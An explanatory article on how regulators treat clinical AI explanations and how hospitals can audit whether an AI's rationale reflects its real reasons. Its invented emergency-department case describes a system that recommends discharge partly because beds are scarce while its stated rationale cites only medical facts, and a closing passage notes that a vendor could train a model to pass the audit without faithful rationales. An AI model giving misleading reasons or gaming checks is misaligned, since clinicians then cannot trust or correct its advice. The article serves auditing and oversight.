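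US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The US Food and Drug Administration's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the exemption.

To meet this condition, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose and the information it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The software should also show the clinician relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or corrupted data. The FDA also says clinicians will understand the software's recommendation better if they can see how it applied its logic to the patient. A tool that matches patients to a guideline can show this accurately by displaying the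 rule and the patient's test result. A language model can write a rationale that looks just as specific, but the FDA's recommendations here don't include testing whether the cited facts affected the answer.

Software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA also notes that urgency worsens automation bias, which includes failing to act when the software gives no prompt. But the agency has not explained which decisions count as time-critical, according to the law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether the term covers the decisions supported by a system that recommends admission or discharge from an emergency department.

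A second set of US rules applies to medical record software, which the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies. ONC's current criterion, *Decision support interventions* (2025), requires certified products to support a list of "source attributes" for predictive tools. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists several of them, including who funded the tool, what it is for and what data its developers trained it on. These facts are the same for every patient, so they can't explain why the tool recommended sending a particular patient home.

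Even this requirement is about to end. On October 28, ONC published a deregulatory rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). From December 28, 2026, the rule removes the 31 source attributes for predictive tools and the developers' duty to manage the tools' risks, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the source attributes while treating patients. Most public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital teams who buy software and monitor its safety. After December 28, those teams will have to ask for the information in their contracts.

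The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring an explanation of an individual decision. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Article 14 requires human overseers to be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias and override its output. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by certain AI-assisted decisions can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only to listed uses, which include emergency triage but not every AI medical device. A false explanation would hardly count as meaningful, but the Act does not prescribe a way to check whether an explanation is true.

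The EU AI Act's duties for AI in medical devices have not started. The Act as adopted in 2024 set them to begin in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028. For the listed uses, such as triage, the Commission proposed moving the start from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

Rules on insurance denials focus on who makes the decision. Under a California law that took effect in January 2025, only a licensed clinician, not an AI, may deny care on grounds of medical necessity. The state also requires health plans to give the clinical reasons for a denial. Those reasons should be the plan's real ones, but a reviewer who adopts an AI's recommendation could sincerely give reasons unrelated to how the AI reached it.

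Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval for treatments shows why someone should check the decisions too. Nonalgorithmic reports, from records the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained, that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas and that the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. So clinicians approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). Some of the vendors' pay came from savings on denials. The approval rates don't measure whether the AI's reasons were accurate.

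| Rule | What someone must explain | Must the reasons be the real ones? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | The basis for a recommendation, if the software is to avoid regulation as a device | Implied, but with no test |
| ONC certification, until December 28, 2026 | Facts about the tool | Not applicable, since it covers no individual reasons |
| EU AI Act | How to interpret the output and, for some uses, the main elements of a decision | Implied, but with no test |
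| California insurance law | The clinical reasons for a denial | Yes for the plan's reasons, but with no test of the AI's |

### An invented case

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that reads the emergency department record and recommends admission or discharge. The system recommends discharging a 76-year-old man with pneumonia because his oxygen level is 95% without extra oxygen, his blood pressure is normal, he is drinking well and he lives with his daughter.

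Three things in the record should worry an auditor. A nurse measured the 95% oxygen saturation while the man was receiving oxygen. A blood test shows that his kidneys are working much less well than last month. The hospital's software has also added the line "no beds free" to the input.

The auditor first needs a complete log of the case, including the exact input, the recommendation, the rationale, the system's settings and the software version. Vendors may not supply all of this. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three scribes they tested, so they could identify the notes only by date, and some notes were six weeks older than the rest. If a vendor replaces its model without telling the hospital, a rerun may test a different system from the one that advised the clinician.

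The log should also include what the clinician did with the advice. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals record which outputs staff reversed and how long each review took. A median review time of four seconds would be a strong sign that nobody was reading the rationales.

### Checking omissions and stated facts

A reviewer who reads the rationale first may think only about the facts it mentions. She should start with the record as it stood when the system gave its advice, and list the facts that a good rationale would include. This makes her check more independent, like that of a nurse who calculates a dose before hearing a colleague's answer. A second reviewer should make her own list, because clinicians will disagree about what matters.

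The list should mark which facts are critical. Jiang and colleagues describe a test in which Ismail and colleagues scored AI models' answers to five difficult clinical scenarios against 184 criteria. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of those most important for safety. If the auditor only counted facts, a rationale that included nine of ten but left out the failing kidneys would score 90%. Jiang and colleagues recommend capping the score when a critical item is missing, so that minor facts can't make up for it. They also recommend scoring completeness separately from correctness.

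If the rationale omits the kidney test, the system may have ignored the test, in which case the recommendation itself may be unsafe. Or it may have weighed the test against the other evidence and left it out of the rationale. The auditor can investigate by changing the result to complete kidney failure and rerunning the case. If the system still recommends discharge, it is probably ignoring the test. If it switches to admission, it can take the test into account, and the fault may lie only in the rationale.

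The reviewer then checks each stated fact against the record and marks it as supported, contradicted or absent. The record supports what the rationale says about the man's blood pressure, drinking and daughter. The rationale also gives his oxygen level correctly as 95%, but it leaves out the extra oxygen he was receiving. The reviewer therefore marks that fact as contradicted, even though a search of the record for "95%" would have found a match.

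This step can't show that a fact is true of the patient, because the record may be wrong. Suppose 10% of the facts in the record are wrong, and the system misreports 5% of the facts it cites. If these errors are independent and never cancel out, 14.5% of the cited facts are wrong about the patient (1 − 0.90 × 0.95), but the audit will find only the 5% that the system misreported. For a small sample, the hospital could check important facts against another source, such as the monitor's own data, the pharmacy or the patient.

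Old entries cause a similar problem because later ones may replace them, as when a doctor stops a drug that last year's notes still list. Jiang and colleagues found no benchmark that explicitly tests whether a model detects such changes. An auditor should therefore treat a fact as supported only if it was still current, even when an old entry matches the rationale word for word.

### Rerunning the case

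The auditor next checks whether the cited facts affected the recommendation. She runs the removal test on each cited fact, then deletes all of them together in case each alone was enough to produce the recommendation. For comparison, she reruns the case unchanged, then again with some facts deleted that the rationale didn't cite.

With 20 runs of each version, the invented case might produce these results.

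| Input | Runs recommending discharge |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19 of 20 |
| Without the oxygen level | 18 of 20 |
| Without the blood pressure | 19 of 20 |
| Without the drinking | 19 of 20 |
| Without the daughter | 18 of 20 |
| Without all four cited facts | 6 of 20 |
| Without four uncited blood results | 19 of 20 |
| "No beds free" changed to "12 beds free" | 4 of 20 |

The joint deletion shows that the cited facts mattered as a group, though an auditor who deleted them only one at a time would conclude that they had no effect on the recommendation. The last row shows that the system would usually have admitted this man if the hospital had had a free bed. It seems to recommend discharge when the patient looks well enough and the hospital is full, but its rationale doesn't mention that the hospital is full, which is a serious omission.

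A clinician who reads this rationale will think the man is well enough to go home on medical grounds alone. Whether a hospital should take bed availability into account, as doctors also do, is a separate question.

At 20 runs each, these eight versions take 160 runs per case, or 9,600 for 60 cases. Twenty runs are enough to detect a drop from 19 to 4, but a drop from 19 to 15 could easily be due to chance.

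In an audit, changing a value is often better than deleting it, because a record with no oxygen level is unusual and the gap itself may affect the system's output. A changed value such as "12 beds free" might appear in the system's input on any quiet day.

The removal test would have missed the bed line because the rationale didn't cite it. The auditor needs her own list of cues that might improperly sway the system, such as bed numbers, insurance status, a nurse's guess at the diagnosis or the time of day, and should test them across many cases. To look for a cue she hasn't thought of, she can delete half of the uncited facts, see whether the answer changes, and repeat with whichever half is responsible. With 40 uncited facts, this takes about six rounds if a single fact is responsible. If two facts have the same effect, she may delete one, see no change and miss both.

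Bolla and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a hypothesis about the model's reasoning. They regard tests of this kind as a way to screen systems rather than certify them. That seems right even for a well-designed audit, because rerunning the model can't show that a fact mattered for the medical reason the explanation gives.

### Grading the reasoning

An AI's explanation can cite true facts that determined its recommendation and still be poor medicine, so clinicians should also judge whether the reasons justify the recommendation. Knowing the outcome distorts such judgments, so these clinicians should not know whether the patient recovered, returned or died, or whether his doctor followed the advice. Someone has to remove later entries from the record first, since a note from a second admission would reveal the outcome.

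Medical educators have tools for grading written reasoning. Jiang and colleagues describe one called IDEA, which scores the summary of the case, the possible diagnoses, the explanation and the alternatives considered. Its reliability was moderate, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.64. A revised version reached 0.84 for doctors' admission notes, which suggests that clearer scoring rules can improve reliability.

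These tools assume that the writer's account of her own thinking is meaningful, which is uncertain even for a doctor and is the point in dispute for an AI. The auditor should therefore report this grade separately from the results of the reruns. Averaging the two could let an eloquent rationale score well despite leaving out a cause of the AI's decision.

### Choosing which cases to audit

Careful review takes too long to do for every patient, so the hospital has to choose a sample. It makes sense to review more of the discharges, particularly for frail patients, because a wrong discharge can send a dangerously ill patient home. A wrong admission usually does less harm, though it takes up a bed and exposes the patient to the risks of a hospital stay.

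Suppose the system makes 10,000 recommendations a month and the hospital can review 300.

| Recommendation | Number in the month | Reviewed | Faulty rationales found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge, high-risk patient | 1,000 | 150 | 15 (10%) |
| Discharge, other patient | 4,000 | 100 | 4 (4%) |
| Admission | 5,000 | 50 | 1 (2%) |

Reviewers found faults in 20 of 300 rationales, or 6.7%, but that figure is too high for the system as a whole because the sample contains so many high-risk patients. To correct it, the auditor weights each rate by the group's share of all recommendations:

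overall rate = (0.10 × 10%) + (0.40 × 4%) + (0.50 × 2%) = 3.6%

About 360 of the month's 10,000 rationales are therefore faulty, rather than 667, assuming for now that the reviewers make no mistakes.

If the hospital had instead sampled in proportion to the size of each group, it would have reviewed only 30 high-risk discharges. The standard error for that group, a measure of how far chance is likely to move the result, would have been 5.5 percentage points instead of 2.4. Sampling the group more heavily raises the standard error of the overall rate slightly, from 1.1 points to 1.3, but this is worth accepting for a much better estimate in the group where a mistake is most likely to kill someone.

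Within each group, the auditor has to choose cases at random. If she picks those staff complained about, she will find more faults, but the percentages will no longer describe the system.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers miss some faults and report others that aren't there. Sensitivity is the share of faulty rationales they flag, and specificity is the share of sound ones they pass. Suppose sensitivity is 0.5, specificity is 0.95, and 200 of 1,000 rationales are faulty.

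| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Passed | 100 | 760 | 860 |

The reviewers report that 14% of the rationales are faulty, when the true rate is 20%. They missed half of the faulty rationales but also flagged 40 sound ones, which brought the reported rate closer to the true rate. Those 40 make up two of every seven rationales they flagged.

In symbols, let t be the true rate and r the reported rate. The reported rate is the sum of the faults caught and the false alarms:

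r = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

Multiplying out the last term and collecting everything that contains t gives:

r = (1 − specificity) + t × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

We can then solve for the true rate:

t = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, t = (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.5 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.45 = 20%. Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct disease surveys for imperfect tests. If the hospital has sampled some groups more heavily, the auditor should correct each group's rate before weighting the rates.

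The correction makes the estimate less certain. In a sample of 300, the reported 14% has a standard error of about 2.0 points from sampling alone. Dividing by 0.45 raises this to about 4.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 11% to 29%.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed sensitivity and specificity. If the reviewers' specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the same 14% would imply a true rate of 10%. If it were 0.86, the estimated rate would be zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. The estimate can also be negative, which means that the assumed specificity is too low or that chance produced unusually few flags.

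A hospital can measure sensitivity by taking sound rationales, changing a fact or removing a critical one, and mixing them in with the ordinary cases without telling the reviewers. Fox and colleagues describe a test set of clinical notes built in a similar way, with a named fact of known importance deliberately left out of each note.

If the reviewers catch 30 of 60 planted faults, their measured sensitivity is 50%, but with so few faults the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 63%. The reported 14% implies a true rate of 28% at the low end of that range and 16% at the high end. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, in which case the test would overestimate the reviewers' sensitivity and the corrected rate would be too low.

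Asking clinicians to confirm faults that someone else has flagged can't replace this test. In the study by Fox and colleagues, the independent clinician confirmed every verified error she saw. That result can show only that the flagged errors were real, not how many errors were missed.

### What if reviewers find nothing?

Suppose a hospital reviews 300 randomly chosen rationales and finds no faults. If the true rate is t and the reviewers never miss one, the chance of this happening is (1 − t)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies:

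(1 − t)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so t = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives an approximation, so the hospital can be fairly confident that no more than about 1% of its rationales, or 100 of the 10,000 it receives each month, are faulty.

But this holds only if the reviewers miss nothing. If they catch half of the faults, each case is half as likely to be flagged, and the limit doubles to 2%. If they catch a fifth, it rises to 5%. In general, the limit is about 3 / (number of cases × sensitivity), so reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.5 need 600 clean cases to support the same claim that perfect reviewers could support with 300.

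An auditor should also be suspicious if reviewers flag no rationales at all. Reviewers with a specificity of 0.95 would wrongly flag about 15 of 300 sound rationales, and the chance that they would flag none is about one in five million. A result of no flags means that the reviewers are much more accurate than that, that someone removed the false alarms afterwards, or that the reviewers didn't check carefully.

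This kind of sampling is impractical for rare faults. To show that a dangerous fault affects no more than one rationale in 1,000, the hospital's reviewers would have to check 3,000 cases without finding it if they never missed it, or 6,000 if they missed it half the time.

### Can software do the checking?

AI checkers could review every rationale instead of 300, and they are already fairly good at checking stated facts. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chung and colleagues that tested checkers on AI-written summaries of hospital stays. The best checker, which had access to the patient's record, agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements (95% confidence interval 92.3% to 94.0%).

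That is a good result, but overall agreement doesn't show how many errors a checker finds. If 50 of 1,000 statements are wrong, two checkers could both agree with clinicians on 93.2% of the 1,000 statements yet find very different numbers of errors.

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements caught | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Correct statements wrongly flagged | 58 of 950 | 23 of 950 |
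| Agreement with clinicians | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Kappa | 0.51 | 0.10 |

A checker that approved everything would reach 95% agreement, more than either, but would catch no errors. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend statistics that correct for chance, such as kappa. A hospital buying a checker should ask for the checker's sensitivity and specificity on errors like those the hospital's own system makes.

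Omissions are harder for a checker to catch than unsupported statements, because it has to work out what should have been there instead of finding evidence for one sentence. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper by Fox and colleagues, reaches the conclusion in its title. Fox and colleagues also describe an earlier test by the UK's medicines regulator, in which an AI judge of radiology summaries confused omissions with unsupported statements, although the radiologists treated them as different faults.

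The list that reviewers make before reading the rationale may help here. Once a clinician has written down "kidneys worse than last month", the checker only has to look for that fact in the rationale, the kind of task it does well. This saves less time than a fully automatic check would, because the clinician still has to write the list.

Automated checkers and clinicians can also report very different error rates. In a scribe vendor's study of 385 consultations by Bergman and colleagues, described by Fox and colleagues, an automated reviewer reported errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without its help reported them in 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the software may have raised many false alarms. Without planted errors, we can't tell which from the two percentages alone.

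It is sensible to have software check every rationale and clinicians review both the ones it flags and a random sample of the ones it passes. If clinicians reviewed only the flagged rationales, the hospital would not learn about the faults the software missed. Suppose the software passes 9,000 of a month's 10,000 rationales, and clinicians find faults in 6 of a random sample of 300 of those. That is 2%, so the software missed about 180 faulty rationales, or more if the clinicians also missed some.

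No checker that only reads the rationale and the record can replace the reruns.

### What carries over from medicine?

Auditing an AI is easier than auditing a clinician in several ways. To learn what happened in a visit, researchers had to hide a recorder or send an actor, and the New Jersey project managed only four actor visits per clinician. An auditor can run thousands of invented patients through an AI system overnight. Because she writes the cases, she knows what care each patient needs. She can also give the system dangerous advice to follow, such as a false hint, without putting a real patient at risk.

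A complete log also avoids some of the disputes that arise in research on notes. When a note described a physical examination but the recording had no evidence of it, the physician might still have done it silently. If the log contains everything the system received, a fact missing from the input can't have come from the patient, so the system must have inferred it or made it up.

However, even a complete log doesn't show why the system gave its answer, so it can't be used to check an explanation the way a tape of a visit can be used to check a note. The auditor has to infer the reason by rerunning the system with parts of the input deleted, and two competent auditors could choose different deletions and reach different conclusions. Auditors should therefore set their procedure in advance and publish it with the results, as researchers should publish the standard they used to count errors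 in notes.

The recommendation often has no reference standard either. If the man recovers after being sent home, he may just have been lucky, and if he recovers after being admitted, he might have done just as well at home. Doctors' decisions have the same problem. The best an audit can usually do is compare the advice with the judgment of several clinicians who don't know the outcome.

After a bad audit result, a hospital can coach a doctor whose notes are inaccurate, though feedback usually helps only a little. With an AI system, it has to rely on the vendor to change the model. If the vendor trains the model to pass the audit, the rationales may score better without becoming more faithful. A rationale that listed every fact in the record would pass any check for omissions, and one that cited a single decisive fact could score 100% on the removal test while leaving out other causes. Using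 both checks makes the audit harder to pass with unfaithful rationales, and the hospital should also keep some of its cues and planted cases secret.

Few hospitals could run this whole audit today, because they can't rerun edited cases on a vendor's system without the vendor's permission. The US rules that are about to end never required vendors to give that access. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 source attributes into their purchase agreements and ask for them again with every model update. The same contract could require the vendor to provide a test copy of the system, a version number for every recommendation and notice of each update, so the hospital knows when its last audit no longer applies.
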